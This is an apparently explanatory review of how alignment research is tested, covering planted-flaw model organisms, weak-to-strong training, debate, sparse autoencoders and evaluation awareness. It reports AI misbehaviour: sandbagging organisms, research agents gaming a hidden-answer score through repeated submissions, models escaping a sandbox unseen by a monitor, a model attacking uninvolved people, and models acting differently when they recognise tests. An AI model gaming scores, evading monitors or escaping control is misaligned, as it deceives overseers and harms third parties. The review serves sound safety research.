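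Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, because crude training damages the model. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens, a method that translates intermediate activity into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Among their own medical models, a planted racial bias was easier to detect in those that had kept more medical knowledge, but a planted gender bias was harder to detect in those that had kept more conversational ability. These are only correlations, and they don't support a simple correction such as halving every score to allow for unrealistic test models.

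Wang and colleagues recommend repairing an organism by averaging its weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_flawed

Lowering q from 1 to 0 takes the flaw from full strength to none. In one model, setting q to 0.8 left a planted age bias about as frequent as at q = 1, while the rest of the model's behaviour moved closer to the original model's.

Organisms built for deception may also be harder to catch than natural cases. Taylor and colleagues note that their red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models never had to reason about it. A model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its written reasoning, but it might also adapt to the investigation, which the red team's models could not do.

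The 2023 proposal anticipated the objection that planted flaws differ from natural ones, and recommended producing flaws in many ways and trusting the conclusions that hold for all of them. AuditBench and *The Model Organism Lottery* follow this advice, and few rankings of methods have stayed the same across the ways of producing flaws. The most consistent conclusions are negative, such as the poor results of honesty steering in AuditBench. If a method can't find planted flaws that are easier to detect than natural ones, there is little reason to rely on it for natural ones. But this argument fails if the training that planted the flaw also damaged the model, because the planted flaw may then be harder to find than a natural one.

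### Organisms compared with ImageNet

AuditBench's ground truth is imperfect because Llama has flaws of its own. The investigator might find a real problem that nobody planted and get no credit for it. The tools also have plenty of room for improvement. The best one led the investigator to the planted flaw in 58% of runs, and the average across all tools was 22.2% on the hardest group.

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because all of its models have a flaw and the investigator gets ten guesses. Yet false alarms were the blue team's main problem in the sandbagging game. A method that flags every model as flawed could do well on AuditBench and still be useless to a company deciding whether to release a model.

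Sheshadri and colleagues ran all the tools themselves, whereas ImageNet's competitors entered their own systems. A specialist in sparse autoencoders could fairly object that an expert would have got more out of them. The models, training data and code are public, so others can try to get better results. *Distill to Detect* (2026), for example, uses AuditBench's investigator to look for hidden preferences, such as a liking for owls, with 30 sessions per model. But because the flaws are published with the models, researchers can tune a method to find those flaws. ImageNet's organisers prevented this kind of tuning by keeping the test labels secret.

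New methods can't always be compared under the same rules. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method that detects a flaw by observing how a model responds to a small amount of further training. The method needs examples of the suspected flaw, while AuditBench's tools do not. A direct comparison would have to give the other methods the same examples or penalize this one for using them. Its rates of missed flaws and false alarms are also unknown.

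Acceptance by sceptics is the condition that models with planted flaws are furthest from meeting. ImageNet was a task the sceptics themselves worked on, so a win there could persuade them. With planted flaws, the main dispute is whether success on them predicts success on natural ones, and a higher score on the same models can't settle that.

The existing benchmarks also cover only part of the field. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to test both scalable oversight and interpretability on model organisms. But none of AuditBench's 13 set-ups is an oversight method, so its scores give no reason to work more or less on scalable oversight.

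## Direct comparisons of alignment methods and what they changed

Researchers test scalable oversight by having a less capable or less informed supervisor oversee a capable model on a task with known answers, so that they can score the result. In weak-to-strong training the supervisor is a smaller model, and in debate it is a judge who lacks part of the information.

### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes its three steps:

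1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model, the student, on these labels, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score is the strong ceiling, the best result one could hope for from the student.

The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

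PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of cases right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 80%. The student has recovered 20 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is two thirds. A student that copied all its supervisor's mistakes would score 60%, for a PGR of zero. To do better, it has to use what it learned before this training to give answers that differ from some of the supervisor's labels.

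Burns and colleagues first trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. They then added a term to the training loss that strengthens GPT-4's confidence in its own answers, which brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

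PGR is noisy when the gap is small, because the formula divides by the gap. In an experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 maths problems and the ceiling was 19.6%. With that many problems, a score in this range has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Dividing by the gap of 8.2 points gives an error of about 0.2 in the PGR, so two methods with PGRs of 0.5 and 0.7 could easily be equally good. The paper got similar results when it repeated the test on 5,000 problems, which reduces the error to about 0.05.

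Using a weaker supervisor widens the capability gap between supervisor and student, but it also makes the task harder. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found larger improvements when the two models were close in size than when a 1.5-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one. The gap may be wider than in any of these experiments when people supervise systems much more capable than themselves, which is the case that matters for alignment.

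### AI agents that work on the score

In 2026 AI agents raised the PGR on one of these tasks almost to its maximum. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task was again to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. The supervisor had half a billion weights and the student had 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

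Some of the agents' methods are easy to follow. One checks whether the supervisor gives the same label to examples that the student represents similarly. It combines this with three other measures of whether a label is trustworthy, and trains the student only on the half of the examples that scores best on these measures. Its PGR was 0.75.

The methods transferred to other tasks with mixed success. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking maths answers and 0.47 on checking code. The second best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues also took a method with a PGR of 0.78 and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. This is weak evidence that the methods fail at scale, because they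 tried only one idea and suspect they got too little signal out of the larger model.

More worryingly, the agents may have discarded useful ideas. Wen and colleagues report that ideas based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that chooses ideas by their score would drop these, much as a researcher testing methods on data from only 150 flowers would have dropped neural networks.

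Without separate starting points, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers, and made less progress. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague direction kept the search broad and led to a higher final score. This experiment tests how a shared score affects the variety of research more cleanly than the history of machine learning can, though nine copies of one model probably have more similar ideas than nine people would.

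Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers secret, as ImageNet's organisers had, but let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked. Some agents learned the right answer to an example by changing only that prediction and checking whether the PGR rose or fell. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. On maths, one agent ignored the supervisor and chose the most common answer to each problem. The researchers had foreseen none of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.

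A follow-up, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, applied agents to ten kinds of bad behaviour with existing public benchmarks, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85%, while the proposals of six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. This comparison favours the agents, because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal by a smaller margin, 20%.

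The fixes also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, but they were mostly refinements of known ideas. For flattery, 98% of the proposed methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own honest answers.

These results make the choice of test more important. A company can now buy months of work on a problem for a few thousand dollars, but only if the problem has a score. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the main obstacle in alignment research. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong training partly because the problem has a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are less tidy.

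### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a less capable judge decides who is right. They hoped a lie would be harder to defend than the truth, because an equally capable opponent could point out the lie's flaws.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The debaters saw a whole digit and argued for different answers by revealing pixels to a judge, a simple classifier that saw only six pixels in total. Even a dishonest debater could not make up pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters picked them.

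*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate between language models on questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story and could quote from it, while the judges had to rely on the debate. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% without a debate. Language-model judges answered 76% correctly, compared with 48% without a debate.

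In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used a wider range of tasks to compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate did better on all the tasks. When the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't, debate also did better than letting the judge answer alone. The results of that second comparison were mixed when the judge was a weaker model with the same information as the debaters.

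Hiding a text from a judge is an easy way to build a test of debate, but lacking a text is a different handicap from being unable to follow an argument. Quotations can make up for a missing text. People who supervise very capable systems would often be unable to follow the argument, and the evidence for debate is much weaker in that case.

Debate also lacks a standard task with fixed debaters and judges. Each study shows that debate can help under the conditions it tested, but someone who develops a new form of debate has no shared best score to compare it with, and the results give funders little guidance on whether to prefer debate to weak-to-strong training.

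### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Interpretability has come closest to an ImageNet moment, although the tests counted against a popular method instead of rescuing a neglected one. The method was the sparse autoencoder, one of the tools in AuditBench. It takes the list of numbers x that represents a model's internal activity at some point and rewrites it as a much longer list z, in which nearly all entries are zero:

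z = σ(xW + b)

x̂ = zV + c

Here σ sets small values to zero, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from z. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make x̂ close to x while keeping few entries of z non-zero. Each entry of z is called a feature and ideally stands for one concept, such as baseball. A language model usually labels each feature after looking at texts that activate it.

Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how closely they reconstructed their input with few active features. This turned out to be a poor guide to whether they had found the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested them on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9% of the features.

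Studies in 2024 tested autoencoders on practical tasks, with mixed results, and broader comparisons with other methods followed in 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts for each of four places inside two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion weights. Its tasks were to detect whether a text contains a concept and to steer the model, which means making it bring the concept into its answers.

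One of the simplest rivals was the difference in means. It averages the model's internal activity over texts with the concept and over texts without it, and subtracts:

w = average of h₊ − average of h₋

Adding a multiple of w to the model's activity steers it towards the concept, and multiplying new activity by w gives a detection score.

A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that mentions baseball in every line but doesn't follow the instruction at all therefore scores zero. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

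| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model in words) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, introduced with AxBench | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

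In steering, prompting's lead over the autoencoder is too large to be due to chance, and it grew with model size. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoder stayed near 0.16. Two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend, but nothing in these results suggests that the autoencoder would overtake prompting on larger models.

The detection results count less against the autoencoder, because most of its deficit disappeared once Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature. A program that only counts words also scored 0.914, so this half of AxBench may be too easy a test to separate good methods, like the UCI datasets on which single-feature rules did well.

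Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a harder detection test. They trained detectors to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used some jailbreaks for training and others for testing. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters.

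A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's raw activity, was nearly perfect at detecting jailbreaks, even new ones. Autoencoders had been expected to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

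Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple baselines could match sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the tasks where SAEs had first looked promising. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they write that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that the improvements kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. Two of them, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on DeepMind's test, so the two studies are not fully independent. But both teams reported results that went against their own earlier work, which makes the findings more credible.

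### The case for sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues thought bad labels partly explained the autoencoder's low score. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to any team sport, it will steer badly mostly because of the label rather than the autoencoder.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts. On several of the websites, autoencoders with these labels steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The autoencoders did nearly as well as prompting at getting the concept into the text, but scored lower overall.

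The reply is only partly convincing, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts from a general list. There may be no good feature for the particular concept a user needs. Prompting also improved with the new labels, presumably because tags are simpler than the old descriptions. Still, a large part of the original result was evidently due to the labels.

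Jørgensen and Hansen also consider it somewhat unfair to compare feature steering with prompting, because developers train models to follow prompts. That is a reasonable point about interpretability as a science, but it matters less to someone who just wants to control a model. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

A better defence is that these tests didn't measure what autoencoders are good at. AxBench and DeepMind's test both specify the concept in advance, so a researcher can collect examples of it and train a detector. An autoencoder doesn't need these examples, so it can find something nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's team used their autoencoder to discover that some of their training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as ending in a bracket. In AuditBench, an autoencoder helped find a model's scepticism about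 AI regulation, which the investigator rarely found through ordinary conversation.

Simpler tools may be enough even for discovery. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a model's individual neurons, which need no extra training. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and the neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. But they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

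### How the results moved effort

Smith and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team would give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough to change their plans, but that they were also persuaded by negative results from other groups, including AxBench, and by the shortage of clear successes. They argued that if autoencoders were really a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

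This is the clearest case in alignment of test results leading researchers to change direction. It meets some of the conditions that made ImageNet persuasive. The margins were wide, several groups got similar results, and the team that gave up much of its work had built and released the autoencoders that lost. The case is weaker in other respects because the field had not agreed beforehand that steering and detection were the right tasks. The winners were also old, simple methods that nobody expects to explain how a model works, so the tests gave researchers a reason to leave autoencoders but did not suggest what to work on instead.

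In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team reports that it spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders by the old measure and learned little about whether the method was useful. The team now recommends that every project have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. It also recommends that researchers try the simplest methods on that task first.

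The main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. The model's rate of bad behaviour in tests had dropped to zero, apparently because it recognised the tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction in its internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They got the best such direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not improve on it.

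Google DeepMind also warns against trusting proxy tasks too far. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it is about to lie could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss real deception. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that supports the new approach, considers this the approach's main risk, because a proxy becomes less reliable the harder people optimise for it.

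In the comments on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, one reader objects to the whole approach, arguing that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that Newton could hardly have said in advance what his mechanics would be for. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The first reader adds that AI researchers once tried to understand thinking, but set this aside with deep learning to pursue more legible measures.

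The history of neural networks partly supports each side. Hinton and his colleagues persisted for years without winning on the standard tests, as the critic would recommend. But they persuaded others only by winning on tasks those people cared about. Many researchers who persisted with other unpopular ideas never won on anything.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts, but over the past year has moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

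Lindsey's reasons have more to do with need than with benchmark scores. The newest models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss what it is doing. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Two leading teams moved in the same direction within about a year of each other, but only one did so mainly because of test results. Anthropic's change might well have happened without AxBench, so it is weak evidence that benchmarks steer the field.

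### Safety scores that follow capability

A benchmark can also direct effort badly if its scores rise whenever models become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues checked how common this is. For each of dozens of models, they combined results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, using the first principal component, which is the weighted sum that best captures the differences between the models. They then correlated this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

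Many of the correlations between capability and safety scores were high. More capable models did better on TruthfulQA, for example, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, but not on MACHIAVELLI, which counts unethical choices in text adventures. When the correlation is 0.9, capability accounts for 81% of the variation in the safety score. A company could then train a larger model in the usual way and present the higher score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

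Researchers who want to know which alignment direction works should therefore be wary of such benchmarks. Whatever makes models more capable would look like the best direction, so researchers would move towards work that companies already have strong reasons to do. Problems that stay the same or get worse as models improve would seem less promising, even though they need the work more.

A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability across models. That correlation comes from comparing different models, few of which had received any special treatment for the problem being measured. If researchers apply two methods to the same model, both start from the same capability, so the difference in scores can still be informative. AxBench makes this kind of comparison, and PGR does something similar by fixing both the supervisor and the ceiling. The researchers still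 need to check that neither method simply made the model better at everything. In its study of ten failures, Anthropic guarded against the opposite problem by rejecting methods that reduced a model's capabilities.

### Which directions have a test

The table sorts some of the main directions by the kind of test available to them. The boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| Direction | Available test |
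|---|---|
| **Shared test** | |
| Weak-to-strong training | PGR, with public data and code |
| Detecting and steering known concepts | AxBench |
| Finding hidden flaws | AuditBench, with planted flaws |
| Reducing familiar failures such as deception, flattery and jailbreaks | Several public benchmarks for each |
| **Demonstrations only** | |
| Debate | Separate experiments with different tasks and judges |
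| Stopping models from acting differently in tests | Case studies such as the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Explaining a model completely | Partial explanations, and artificial data with known features |
| **No test** | |
| Supervising open-ended work, such as planning research, by systems more capable than people | None |
| Preventing failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark | None |
| General theories of how intelligent agents behave | None |

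Research directions with shared tests are mostly those where researchers can write down the right answer in advance. Whether a direction has a shared test is a poor guide to its importance. Completely explaining a model would probably help more with a dangerous system than steering a model towards the topic of baseball, but researchers have agreed on a score only for steering.

A shared test also hasn't been enough to draw many researchers to a direction or drive many away. Weak-to-strong training has had a clear measure since 2023, but it compares methods within that direction and can't show whether weak-to-strong training is better than debate. The autoencoder results had more influence because they compared a favoured method with prompting and linear probes, which came from outside its tradition.

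Some of the missing tests could be built with modest work. Debate researchers could agree on a set of questions, debaters and judges, and include tasks where the judge has all the information but can't follow the reasoning. They could also report how much of the gap between an unaided judge and an expert debate recovers, as a share of that gap, which would put their results on the same scale as PGR. For open-ended research planning, Anthropic suggests training AI evaluators with better weak-to-strong methods, but the test would then depend on the success of a method it might be used to judge.

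## Why alignment tests may mislead or be impossible to build

New tests for debate or research planning would help only if their results carry over from today's models to much more capable ones. A method for overseeing AI systems might outperform every alternative on 2026 models but fall behind on 2030 models, much as SVMs lost their lead when datasets grew.

### Today's models as a small dataset

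One proposed safeguard is to train a second AI system to report what the first one knows, including whether it is considering deception. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, compares this to scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. Scanning tools that became very good at decoding vision in early mammals might fail on humans, who have language and abstract mathematics, and good results on the earlier animals would not have predicted that failure. Soares expects AI to go through a similar jump, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities start to extend to many new areas but the goals it learned in training do not.

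Recent tests of monitoring suggest that a safeguard can weaken quickly from one generation of models to the next. AI companies often have one model monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any steps. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Tests on the earlier models would therefore have made monitors that read written reasoning look more dependable than they now are.

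AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, had a success rate of 32%, so the rate hasn't risen steadily. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

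Researchers could look for early signs of a reversal by applying the rival methods to a family of models that differ only in size and plotting the scores against size. If the leading method's advantage shrinks steadily as the models grow, the other method deserves more support than its scores alone would justify. If the advantage holds over a wide range of sizes, it will probably hold for somewhat larger models too. But a smooth trend can't rule out an abrupt change later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

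The range of sizes also has to be wide. Anthropic's AI agents tried their fixes for bad behaviour over less than a fivefold range. The vision transformer overtook convolutional networks as training data increased more than 200-fold, so a comparison as narrow as Anthropic's could easily have missed that reversal.

None of this shows that the current rankings are wrong. Even the smallest experiments comparing transformers with LSTMs favored the right method. A reversal needs a cause, and sometimes people can identify it in advance, as Bengio and LeCun did when they pointed out that kernel methods can't learn features. It helps to ask what an alignment method relies on that a stronger model may not provide. Reading a model's written reasoning, for example, works only as long as the model needs to write it out. Finding planted goals may also get harder. Jordan Taylor of AISI, giving a personal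 view, thinks that investigators can usually find them today but may be playing on "easy-mode".

### A failure that comes only once

Tests on a series of ever stronger models would still leave out the case that worries Soares most, an AI system that can do science by itself and could use this ability to overpower everyone else. Such a system, he argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), has options it never had in training. He compares it to Bob, a candidate for dictator of a country, whom people first try out as mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well while his neighbours can still throw him out, but this is poor evidence of what he will do once he has an army.

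More tests of the same kind don't help much. If a model behaves well in n independent tests, its rate of bad behaviour is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests. But this bound applies only if later cases are drawn from the same conditions as the tests, so Bob's trial in the town doesn't limit his rate of bad behaviour as head of state.

Soares accepts that researchers could imitate the critical situation in a laboratory, for instance by making a system believe it has an opportunity to take over. To know whether the imitation is close enough, they would need a theory of how the system thinks, and the first real opportunity would also be the first real test of that theory. He points out that even successful theories can fail under new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it fails at speeds close to that of light. One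 of the few early signs was that Mercury's orbit shifted by about 43 arcseconds per century more than the theory could explain.

The case for learning by experiment is that deep learning developed this way. Researchers tried things and kept what worked, often without a theory to explain it. Alignment could progress similarly, with researchers fixing the failures of each generation of models and using the models they trust to help supervise the next. This plan requires AI progress to be slow enough for people to learn from each generation. It could also leave a company with ambiguous evidence about whether its newest system is safe.

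A commenter on Soares's essay cites the Wright brothers, who began with the accepted theory of flight, discovered that much of it was wrong, and collected their own measurements. According to the commenter, they solved steering only once their gliders flew well enough for them to study it. The example is a good argument against working out all of alignment on paper first. It is a weaker reply to the one-chance argument, because the brothers could crash a glider and build another.

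Much therefore depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind come first, as some do. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, through software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulations and found similar behaviour in models from other companies. People noticed this failure, so researchers could study it and try to prevent it.

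But a system that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would give no such warning. The one-chance argument is therefore strong for failures that depend on a system having real power and knowing it, but weak for failures caused by carelessness or misunderstanding the task. Benchmarks can compare remedies for careless behaviour even if they can't reproduce the situation Soares describes. He also suggests keeping the first critical task modest, since an imperfect theory can still be good enough, as Newton's is for putting a satellite into orbit.

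### Whether alignment has a ground truth

Lotfi and colleagues argue that alignment has no correct answer independent of people's judgment. Image classification does, because whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the program that classifies it. People have to decide through deliberation what counts as aligned, interpretable or safe, and they disagree. Benchmarks of ability also earned trust over decades in which better scores went together with better systems, and alignment benchmarks have no comparable record. If researchers settle on a score too early, they will optimize for whichever definition caught on first, and work that might have led to a better definition will lose support.

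Fairness, one of the cases Lotfi and colleagues cite, shows how definitions can conflict. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that several reasonable standards for a tool that predicts reoffending can't all hold at once. In a made-up example, two groups have 100 people each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The tool treats the groups equally in two ways: it flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In group A it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so it wrongly flags 20% of the people who won't reoffend. In group B it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, so the same rate is only 5%. Making these two rates equal would require giving up one of the other two equalities, and no dataset can settle which standard is right.

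One of the five objections Lotfi and colleagues answer is that benchmarks have produced enormous successes. They reply that benchmarks mostly selected among ideas that had survived without them. The mathematical core of backpropagation, for example, appeared in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors, which didn't mention neural networks. They admit that nobody can observe the ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks, but they argue that people protect endangered species without knowing which will turn out to be essential, and that the narrowing of AI research is measurable. This narrowing only partially supports their case, since research would also narrow if people had correctly recognised what works, which Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge as one of several causes.

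Another objection is that rich companies can already ignore benchmarks and fund unusual work. Lotfi and colleagues respond that those companies would then decide which questions anyone explores. Critics also say that alignment needs more measurement, because training on people's ratings of answers succeeded because researchers could evaluate it. Lotfi and colleagues also want better measures, but they don't want scores to decide which research survives until someone has shown that the scores track the real goal. The remaining objection, that this protection could shelter bad research, is the hardest for them to answer.

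Lotfi and colleagues' main argument works better for broad goals than for narrow ones. Whether a model shares "human values" depends on whose values one means, but it is a matter of fact whether the model escaped from a sandbox or has a hidden objective that researchers planted. Calling hidden objectives bad is a value judgment, but hardly anyone disputes it. Even in the fairness example, each standard is easy to measure on its own, and people disagree about which one to prefer. They exempt practical constraints such as speed and energy use, and could reasonably have exempted some safety properties too.

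The point about unproven scores also applies to narrow targets. A method's success at finding planted objectives may not predict its success at finding natural ones. The only way to find out is to compare test results with what happens outside the test, which is already possible for some everyday behaviour.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the field wastes only some effort if they are wrong, but may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. This underestimates the first risk. Alignment has few researchers and perhaps little time, so moving people from a useful, measurable problem to a fruitless, unmeasurable one could also do serious harm.

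### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often recognise that they are being tested and may act differently as a result, whereas a program in the ImageNet contest processed a photograph the same way whether or not it came from the test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and the report by 凤凰网, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

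How often models write that they suspect a test is an unreliable measure of how often they recognize one. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Anyone who relied on what the models wrote would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

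The figure of 96% also doesn't show how misleading a test is. Suppose for simplicity that suspicion is the only relevant difference between tests and real use. Then

bad behaviour in use − bad behaviour in tests = (s_test − s_use) × (b_unsuspecting − b_suspecting)

where s is the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, and b is how often it behaves badly with or without that suspicion. Take s_test = 96% and invent the rest: the model suspects a test in 10% of real cases, and behaves badly 1% of the time when it is suspicious and 9% when it isn't. Tests would show bad behaviour in 1.3% of cases, and real use in 8.2%. But if the model were just as suspicious at work, or behaved the same either way, the gap would vanish.

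Researchers therefore need to measure more than whether models know they are being tested. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company, and examined whether they could tell tests from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness of testing changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's tools for reading internal activity linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the model's audit conversations, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models.

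Being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reports that removing models' awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour (*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, 2025). But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Merely telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correctly telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results substantially, while a wrong description made them worse.

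A small experiment shows how this could distort a benchmark. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of the older Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the newer model's lead from 23 points to 46. Because the line hinted at what the benchmark measured, the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's.

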